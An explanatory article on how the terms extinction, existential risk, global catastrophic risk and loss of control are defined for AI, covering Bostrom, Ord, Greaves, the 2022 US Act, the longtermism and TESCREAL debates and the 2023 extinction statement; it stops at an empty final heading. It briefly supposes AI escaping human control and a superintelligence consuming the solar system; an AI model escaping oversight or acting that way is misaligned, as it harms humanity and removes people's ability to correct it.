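# Extinction, Existential Risk, Catastrophic Risk and Loss of Control: How the Gravest Risks of AI Are Named

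## What each term counts: definitions from 2002 to 2022

Extinction risk, existential risk, global catastrophic risk and loss of control are names for the gravest harm that artificial intelligence might do. Philosophers and risk researchers developed the first three with many dangers in mind, including nuclear war, asteroids, engineered diseases and AI. Governments, companies and campaigners have since adopted them for AI in particular. The terms cover different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Extinction means the death of every human being, while the world might recover from a global catastrophe within a generation, and loss of control may hurt nobody.

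Whether the 1918 influenza pandemic counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. It reached almost every part of the globe and killed a few percent of the people then alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic list it among past global catastrophes in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the philosopher Toby Ord mentioned a stricter definition, under which a single disaster must kill at least a tenth of humanity. The Black Death may have met that threshold, but the 1918 flu did not. Ord added that neither really posed an existential risk, since civilization did not collapse even in Europe, where the plague killed about a third of the population. Someone who warns that AI could cause a global catastrophe may therefore mean an event like the 1918 pandemic or one several times deadlier,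 while someone who warns of an existential catastrophe means something that has never happened.

### The six boxes of 2002

Existential risk was the first of these terms to get a technical definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes a grid of six boxes. Bostrom put examples in five of them: a stolen car (personal, endurable), death (personal, terminal), a recession in one country (local, endurable), genocide (local, terminal) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global, endurable). The sixth box, for risks that are global and terminal, contains only an X, and Bostrom called these existential risks.

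Bostrom called a risk terminal if it would either annihilate its targets or permanently prevent them from living anything like the life they aspire to. The word is slightly misleading, because a risk can be terminal without causing death, as a lifetime in prison is for one person. An endurable risk may do enormous damage, but people recover from it or find some way to cope. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though he granted that both would be horrible, and terminal for many of their victims. He also did not consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan an existential risk, because humanity as a whole would keep its prospects.

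The formal definition follows from the grid. An existential risk is one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of the definition, which has caused most of the trouble since, makes duration matter as much as destruction. A worldwide Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable, but a permanent one could be existential, even if it killed no more people in its first decade.

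Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds, with names borrowed in part from T. S. Eliot. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people live on but can never develop into "posthumanity", his term for a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and life spans. A shriek is a posthuman future that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman society gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value. Bostrom lists AI among the bangs, as "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, a person asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

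Two more features of the 2002 account matter for later arguments about AI. Bostrom held that trial and error, the ordinary way of managing danger, fails for existential risks because nobody gets a second try. He also judged risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counted the test as the first existential risk humans created because those who ran it could not be sure.

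### A wider term, with two fixed points

Bostrom and Cirkovic used a broader category, "global catastrophic risk", for their 2008 book, whose chapters run from super-volcanoes to nuclear terrorism to AI. They admitted that the term has no sharp definition and used it loosely for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They did not count a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but they did count one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, even if some region of the world escapes untouched. They left the definition vague in the thousandfold range between those figures because they saw no need yet for an exact cut-off.

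Seth Baum, in a review of the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, simplified this to a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. His version is easier to use than the original but slightly stricter, because it excludes a disaster that kills one million people, a case Bostrom and Cirkovic leave undecided. Other researchers have set the threshold at a tenth or a quarter of the world's population. A tenth is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the 2008 figure, so two experts can both speak of a global catastrophe and mean very different minimum death tolls.

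Global catastrophes in the 2008 sense have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic name both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, among others. An event can also qualify on grounds other than deaths, since they list "worldwide tyrannies" among possible global catastrophes.

The book also redrew the grid. It added a level of scope above the global, "trans-generational", for harm that reaches every generation that could come to exist, and existential risks moved up into that row. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, traced the change to the awkward case of ageing. Ageing kills everyone alive, everywhere, which sounds global and terminal, and yet the species carries on. With the extra row, ageing drops out of the existential box. How much worse an existential catastrophe is than a merely global one depends, as Bostrom and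 Cirkovic noted, on how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve. (Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, gives them a great deal.)

### Ord's definition and the Act of 2022

Bostrom later revised the 2002 wording to count only *premature* extinction, because the laws of physics make humanity's eventual extinction inevitable, and extinction that comes as late as possible is not a catastrophe anyone could act on. Ord then shortened the definition. In his 2020 book, as quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Writers often blur the two terms, but the post distinguishes the catastrophe from the risk, which is the chance that it will happen.

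In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divided existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape (unrecoverable dystopia). He deliberately left the thresholds vague. Most of humanity's potential must be gone, but the destruction need not be complete, and a remote chance of recovery may remain.

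An existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, also need not look like what most people would call a catastrophe. If humanity irreversibly gave up all further technological progress, he would count that as one, provided that our potential greatly exceeds what we have now. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do lifelong damage.

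Ord, too, uses "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. In his Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he spoke of humanity or "our rightful heirs", who might be digital beings, as long as they could fulfil the potential people have now.

The U.S. Congress defined both terms much more plainly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on December 23, 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. Its definitions, now in the U.S. Code, contain no numbers. Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

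For the purposes of this US federal Act, an existential risk is only a risk of extinction. The definition excludes Bostrom's crunches and Ord's dystopias. Some of these would presumably count as global catastrophes, since a permanent tyranny could well "set back" civilization, but the Act has no separate term for a catastrophe that people survive but never recover from.

The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies, but the definition does not name AI. An earlier text before the U.S. Congress included threats that could "lead to human extinction". The enacted version drops that phrase and adds the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which brings the meaning closer to ordinary emergency planning. The Act separately defines a "catastrophic incident"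 as a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", which might include a bad hurricane. It therefore uses "catastrophic" for both global threats and regional disasters.

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these risks. The department published the first one in the autumn of 2024 (Pielke, 2024). The title of Pielke's article, *Global Existential Risks*, combines the Act's two terms.

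### Which term contains which

Under the philosophers' definitions, premature human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and existential catastrophes are a small, especially severe subset of global catastrophes. A permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe but not extinction, because it can destroy humanity's potential while billions of people go on living. A disaster that kills 10 million people is normally only a global catastrophe. It would become existential only if it set off something worse, such as a war that ended in a collapse with no recovery.

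Bostrom and Cirkovic define existential risks as a subset of global ones, but Ord's quieter examples do not fit neatly into this arrangement, because a world that peacefully renounces technology has not obviously harmed anyone's well-being. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that whether such a world belongs in the middle ring at all depends on one's values.

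In practice, people use one term to mean another. The post for Convergence Analysis collected cases where writers said "existential" and meant extinction, and others where they used it for events that come nowhere near destroying humanity's potential. It advised writers to say "extinction" when they mean extinction. Careful authors sometimes merge the terms anyway. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article from Cambridge, first explains that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, then covers only extinction scenarios and treats the two terms as interchangeable. That is harmless in an article that announces it, but a reader who sees only the word "existential" in a headline can't tell which sense the writer intends.

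Loss of control describes a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. Official documents, most of them from 2023 onward, differ over how much of this they require. The term falls outside this nest because the nested terms are defined by the size of the outcome. Loss of control may cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord named out-of-control AI and an engineered pandemic as the most likely sources of human extinction. But loss of control may also do little harm if engineers soon shut the system down.

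Loss of control can also be permanent, which makes it harder to separate the cause of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself. If people could never again decide what happens to them, many would say that humanity had lost its potential on that day, whether or not anybody died. Others would say it depends on what the AI systems did next. The philosopher Hilary Greaves takes the second view in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), which holds that even the replacement of humanity by AI need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the future contains large numbers of beings with very good lives.

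An existential catastrophe can happen without any loss of control over AI. An asteroid could kill everyone with no AI involved, or a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI to oppress the whole world permanently.

### What is "potential"?

Bostrom and Ord both define existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, but Ord chose not to define exactly how possible futures determine that potential. Greaves tried three ways of defining this.

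Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves thinks this definition fails, mainly because of a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". In it, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it. The takeover is surely an existential catastrophe. But because people might still overthrow the regime, the best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential.

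On another reading, potential is how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best course open to it. This reading has a different flaw, since it assumes that humanity will follow that course, and a locked-in dictatorship is frightening because humanity will not.

The reading Greaves prefers is expected value: the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability. Write *E* for the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*<sub>C</sub> for its expected value once event C has happened, and *E*<sub>X</sub> for its expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

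*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > α (*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>)

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent and would accept 50. Put simply, the event must cost nearly as much as extinction would, or more. Suppose the future is worth 100 now and 0 after extinction, and that life under the dictatorship is worth almost nothing. With a 1 percent chance of escape back to the old prospects, the takeover leaves an expected value of about 1. The loss is 99, which exceeds 90, and the case comes out as it should.

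It matters whose probabilities the definition uses. If people discover in the tenth year of a dictatorship that it is permanent, their estimate of the future's value drops sharply that day, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore wants *E*<sub>C</sub> to reflect only what an event causes, not what it reveals. She also concedes that the approach measures other catastrophes against extinction, and so works only for people who think premature extinction is enormously bad. Some moral views deny that, but people who hold them might still think a permanent tyranny terrible.

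Torres had raised a more basic objection in 2015, that expected value needs a scale of value and no fact settles which scale is right. A transhumanist may say that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may say it would do so by returning to hunting and gathering. Both can accept Bostrom's definition and still disagree about nearly every case. Torres also saw a problem with "permanent", since a collapse that lasted a billion years and then ended would not qualify.

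Torres added two counterexamples about extinction itself. In the first, people slowly evolve into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* disappears but nothing bad has happened, which is a problem for anyone who equates existential risk with the end of our species. In the second, machine minds copied from the uploaded brain of a religious extremist wipe out humanity, then build a magnificent civilization across the cosmos. Read literally, the 2002 definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life survives and flourishes. Torres tentatively proposed defining the victims as the present population or any future one that we care about. That gives the intended answer in both cases, though it makes explicit that the definition depends on somebody's values.

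*Democratising Risk*, a later critique of the field, takes the same point further, arguing that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions. It recommends studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. The 2022 Act avoids most of this difficulty because whether everyone has died is a question of fact, but under its definition a permanent tyranny no longer counts as "existential".

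### Five scenarios

The table below applies the definitions to five cases. It classes each case by what has actually happened, so "existential" means that an existential catastrophe has occurred.

| Scenario | Extinction (also "existential" in the 2022 Act) | Existential (Bostrom, Ord) | Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Global catastrophe (2022 Act) | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
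| An attack kills 60 people | No | No | No | No | Only if an AI system outside human control carried it out |
| A pandemic kills 20 million | No | No, if civilization recovers | Yes | Probably | Only if such a system caused it |
| A permanent global tyranny | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if people no longer control the AI systems involved |
| An AI escapes and harms no one | No | No | No | No | Yes, if people cannot easily regain control |
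| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if such a system caused it |

The attack that kills 60 people falls far short of every test of scale in the table, although it would meet the 50-death threshold that several American states later wrote into their AI laws. The pandemic is only a "probably" under the Act because Congress set no figure, though severe global pandemics are the first example in the Act's list of threats. In the last row, Bostrom's "yes" would become a "no" if the machines were murderous but flourishing, as in Torres's example. Ord could still say yes by arguing that such machines are not humanity's rightful heirs.

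The difference between a risk and a catastrophe matters most for the escaped AI. Nothing terrible has happened, so the entry in every outcome column is "no". But Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because nobody could be certain beforehand that it was safe. By the same reasoning, an escaped AI may be an existential risk for as long as people cannot rule out that it will do something irreversible.

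## Existential risk after longtermism, FTX and the TESCREAL critique, 2020–2024

By the early 2020s the term "existential risk" had become closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, although Bostrom's definition doesn't tie the term to any movement. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), the founders of the field in the early 2000s were mostly transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people outgrow their present bodies and minds. After 2009 effective altruists brought the field much more interest and support, along with the ethics of longtermism. Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have joined more recently, and they take less interest in the ethics.

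Much of the money for existential risk research came from a handful of rich donors. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at two of the field's main research centers, in Oxford and Cambridge, listed them in a footnote to *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. Elon Musk gave the $10 million that started the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found Kemp's center. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI, not all of them existential. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described existential risk as "a field funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists).

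### The longtermist argument

Longtermists argue that future people matter morally no less than people alive now, and that there may be a great many of them. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people (ten thousand trillion) if humanity never leaves Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>58</sup> if our descendants spread through space and run happy minds as computer simulations. Longtermists also judge an action by its expected value. They conclude that if that many lives depend on humanity's survival, even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs nearly anything else a person could do.

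Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, it saves eight lives in expectation. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people, it saves

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>

or 10 million. A health program that was certain to save nine million living people would come second. With Bostrom's larger figure, a cut of one in 10<sup>50</sup> would be worth 100 million lives, although nobody could measure a change that small, or even tell whether the project had made extinction more likely instead. This is what alarmed critics. The sum seems to permit neglecting people who exist, or even harming them, for the sake of people who may never exist, and the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about the size of the future.

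It also depends on the moral assumption, which many people reject, that creating an extra happy person is as good as saving one who is already alive. Cremer and Kemp associate this assumption with total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall.

Longtermists disagree about how much priority to give future generations. In a 2019 paper quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading effective altruist, suggested that people evaluating an action could ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. MacAskill later distinguished "strong longtermism", the view that future generations are *the* key moral priority of our time, from plain longtermism, the view that they are *a* key priority. In a forum discussion, he explained that he preferred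 to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident of it and because both versions lead to the same actions most of the time.

The argument also changed what "not existential" implied. Torres began *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* with Tallinn's 2020 remark that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". The remark is unremarkable under Bostrom's definition, since people might recover even from severe warming. But if existential risks matter a million times more than everything else, "not existential" begins to sound like "not very important". Torres had once been a longtermist and had tried in 2015 to repair Bostrom's definition, but now called both longtermism and the idea of existential risk dangerous, and described the movement as a secular religion that serves elites.

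### The argument over dropping longtermism

Some people who worked on AI risk thought they didn't need any of this philosophy. In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, argued that two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1 percent chance. His own estimate for AI was perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He was highly skeptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thought this made little difference to what he should do. A 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths is 80 million deaths in expectation, without counting future generations.

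But leaving out longtermism changes which outcomes matter. For a longtermist, a disaster that kills 99 percent of people is very different from one that kills everybody, because survivors might rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Nanda cared much less about the distinction. He pointed out that killing everyone is hard, since that includes Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines, and the collapse of civilization seemed bad enough to be worth a career spent preventing it. So his argument applies about as well to a global catastrophe as to an existential one, even though he kept "x-risk" in the title.

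Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander turned the point into advice about branding in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (Alexander, 2022). He noticed that the movement was increasingly using "long-termism" to present itself to the public, in the names of funds and in the promotion of MacAskill's forthcoming book, *What We Owe the Future*. He thought philosophers who were motivated by the far future should say so. With everyone else he preferred to talk about existential risk, because the problem is obvious ("you and everyone you know might die") and people can argue about whether the danger is real without first accepting a disputed moral theory. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast even odds that AI would transform the world by 2052, well within the lifetimes of many of his readers.

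Alexander also tried to find a case in which the two approaches would disagree. Suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and that someone can either lift a billion people out of it for certain or take a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. Someone who counts only people alive at the time would value both options equally, at 100 million lives, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander admitted that he had invented the guaranteed billion to make the two options equal. In practice, he argued, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 living people, whom good charities could save for about $30 million, and spending that much on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million. The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar conclusion in *What's long-term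 about “longtermism”?*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring.

MacAskill disagreed, partly because of message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities. He wrote in his reply to Alexander that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done noticeably better with the educated public than "existential risk", the term Alexander considered plainer. He added that many people hated the idea of AI risk and took it for a "tech bro issue" or a doomsday cult.

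His deeper objection was that a movement should promote its goals and not just the means that currently serve them. Someone who cares about AI only because it might kill them could decide that the chance of a blissful, endless life is worth the risk, and push to build it faster. If AI progress slowed, they might lose interest. And people campaigning against extinction might overlook a future in which everyone survives but AI permanently locks in bad values, which MacAskill thought accounted for a large share of what humanity could lose. MacAskill is right on this last point, because a slogan about everyone dying leaves out such a future. Alexander's case is stronger for the narrower task of persuading a stranger that extinction is worth preventing.

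### FTX

When Alexander wrote, one of the field's newest funders was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, promised to support "ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects", but Alexander observed that its typical biosecurity or nuclear project aimed to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years. FTX and its sister company, Alameda Research, also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, about 70 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year, according to Globaia. Although this was an investment rather than a donation, critics later cited it alongside the grants as evidence of close ties between effective altruist money and the AI industry.

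FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it could not return its customers' money, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The movement lost a major donor. Its critics had feared what the arithmetic could lead to, and they now had a real example in a man who spoke of helping future generations but had badly harmed people in the present. His crimes had no bearing on whether AI might kill everyone, but they gave outsiders a reason to distrust the people who said it might.

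It is harder to establish how much the scandal hurt the movement's reputation. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda (2025) announced that he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent", a description that others connected with the movement had adopted. He called FTX a good reminder not to "do evil things for galaxy brained altruistic reasons", but saw no conflict between that and trying to do good effectively. His statement suggests that the label had become awkward for insiders, but it is little evidence of what the general public thought. FTX was also not the only possible cause, since MacAskill had already reported complaints about the movement's association with billionaires while his book was getting its first reviews.

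### From the field's methods to its ancestry

Cremer and Kemp criticized the field from within nearly a year before FTX collapsed. They called the study of human extinction commendable and overdue, but objected to what they named the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They found this approach in most of the field's best-known publications and in its standard definitions.

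The best example in *Democratising Risk* resembles Ord's case of a world that gives up technological progress. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. As *Democratising Risk* pointed out, that standard puts a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology in the same class as extinction by nuclear war, although most people would hardly use the same word for both.

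To show that these values were unusual, Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers were consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results), a broader group that includes the total utilitarians. They also cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. These figures are suggestive at best, and the second describes one association's members, not the people studying existential risk in 2021. Cremer and Kemp conceded that an unpopular view may still be correct, but argued that it was unwise and undemocratic to study a danger to all of humanity through the values of so few, especially when those values might seem to justify extreme measures.

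Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Émile Torres made a far more sweeping case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to minds and technologies that expand without limit, singularitarians expect machines to surpass people fairly soon, and rationalists train themselves to reason better, often with AI in mind. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres asked why so many organizations are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do practically any intellectual task, when its purpose is undefined and earlier attempts have done real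 harm. They drew on the writings of the movement's leaders, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics.

Gebru and Torres argue first from the ideologies' ancestry. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society, and the other six ideologies have close links to the transhumanist movement. Gebru and Torres also point to people and money. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, set up to work on superintelligent AI, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, according to Globaia. The paper also quotes discriminatory remarks by leading figures and describes a fixation on IQ. It repeats Cremer's account of effective altruists' internal scoring system, in which a candidate with a normal IQ of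 100 would lose points and only those above 120 could gain them.

Gebru and Torres compare the bundle to a religion with a heaven and an apocalypse, in which AGI will either solve every problem or destroy humanity. They contend that both stories serve as reasons to build AGI, the first because the prize is so great and the second because the right people must build it before the wrong people do. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organizations while they release unsafe products and avoid blame for the damage. The related claim that such talk distracts from present harms became a dispute of its own. Gebru and Torres conclude that a machine meant to do everything cannot be tested properly, and that engineers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

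If they are right, anyone who uses the term "existential risk" names a danger and also repeats half of the story that drives the race. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records that some researchers in AI ethics already thought these ideologies undermined the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the critique to argue that the movement leaves Black and marginalized people out of the humanity whose future it wants to secure.

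### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan granted that the acronym can help newcomers to Silicon Valley see assumptions that everybody there shares. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as that leaders should be chosen by vote, which a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan argued that Torres treats shared assumptions as shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Since the label covers both men, nobody can learn from it what a person wants to do about AI or whether they think it is dangerous. Brennan added that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

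Gebru and Torres had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. Their evidence for that narrower claim is fairly good, at least for some founders and early donors, but it is much weaker as an argument about risk. Huxley's views on heredity can't settle whether engineers could control a system more intelligent than they are. Neither can Bankman-Fried's fraud, which shows only that a large movement will contain some people who do evil things. Brennan wrote that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud.

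Brennan's answer on longtermism resembles Nanda's. Torres had asked what would be "off the table" for people who believe that paradise is at stake. Brennan replied that philosophers do debate whether a minute cut in extinction risk could justify killing someone, but most treat that conclusion as a paradox to escape, and hardly anyone has rearranged their life over a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI generally expect the danger well before 2100. Longtermism by itself also doesn't make climate change a low priority. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, which would give a longtermist reason for drastic action if other risks did not look larger. On this account, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about a factual question, how dangerous AI is.

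That seems right about most of the work people actually do, but it doesn't address the arithmetic. Brennan acknowledged that effective altruists find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping where they do.

Torres, the best-known critic of "existential risk" as an idea, is also deeply worried about extinction, while rejecting longtermism. In passages that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is further than many of the people described by the acronym TESCREAL would go.

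### What the funders call it

Some funders preferred "global catastrophic risk" even before the scandal. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, announced a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund on October 26, 2022, about two weeks before FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy was using the phrase by December 2021, when Cremer and Kemp counted more than $37 million of its grants under that heading. The broader term lets a grantmaker fund pandemic preparations without claiming that a pandemic might end humanity. MacAskill's message tests suggest that it also sounded better, but they don't show why either organization chose it.

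Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons. The organization had begun as, in effect, the outsourced staff of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and outsiders still equated the two even though it now worked with many donors. People also confused it with better-known organizations. The word "open" had partly referred to an unusual degree of transparency, including published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff had not kept up as they grew. The first reason fits figures in *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*, which reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on the organization's recommendation, mostly to global health.

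The stated reasons for the name change do not include effective altruism, longtermism or FTX. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their funders, explains the change as an attempt to distinguish the organization from its earlier grantmaking coalition, which is also a structural reason rather than a reputational one. There is little documented evidence that the funder, despite its close links to effective altruism, changed its name to distance itself from the movement after 2022. Coefficient Giving still funds effective altruist groups and still has a fund with "global catastrophic risks" in its title. Its former name mentioned neither effective altruism nor existential risk.

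## The 2023 extinction statement and the surveys of AI researchers

While grantmakers spoke of "global catastrophic risk", two open letters in the spring of 2023 used starker terms and reached a much larger public. The Future of Life Institute published the first in March. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They made much of their case through questions, asking whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away every job, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading labs, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

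The letter does not make clear who or what would gain the control that people lost, or whether anybody would die. One line warns of nonhuman minds that might replace us, and another objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so a reader could worry about machines, companies or both.

### One sentence about extinction

The second letter was blunter. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

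The Center for AI Safety chose the word "extinction" because it thought people were avoiding it. The preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people were discussing many risks from AI but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who took those risks seriously would know how many others did. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. He also believed the word was accurate, writing in an email quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI poses serious risks of human extinction and that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

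The Center kept the statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the dangers, or about what to do, could sign the same text. The March letter had combined its warning with a call for a six-month pause, which lost it the support of people who shared its concern but disagreed with the pause. Hendrycks said the Center did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message.

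In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he gave separate reasons for the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war. He said that hardly anyone had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also said that countries had cooperated on nuclear weapons, which suggested that they could do so again. Neither reason requires AI to be as dangerous as nuclear war. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", sounds like a claim about the size of the danger, but the statement itself concerns only how much priority the danger deserves. The statement also compares extinction with two dangers that would most likely leave survivors.

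More than 350 people had signed when the statement came out. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook.

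Politicians quickly took up the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and said his government was "looking very carefully at this". In November he hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*, the head of the United Nations said that people must take such warnings seriously. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

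An earlier issue, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, also reported a change in Washington. A few months before, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, but now a federal research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. The White House published that plan a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused the change.

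### How it would happen, and to how many

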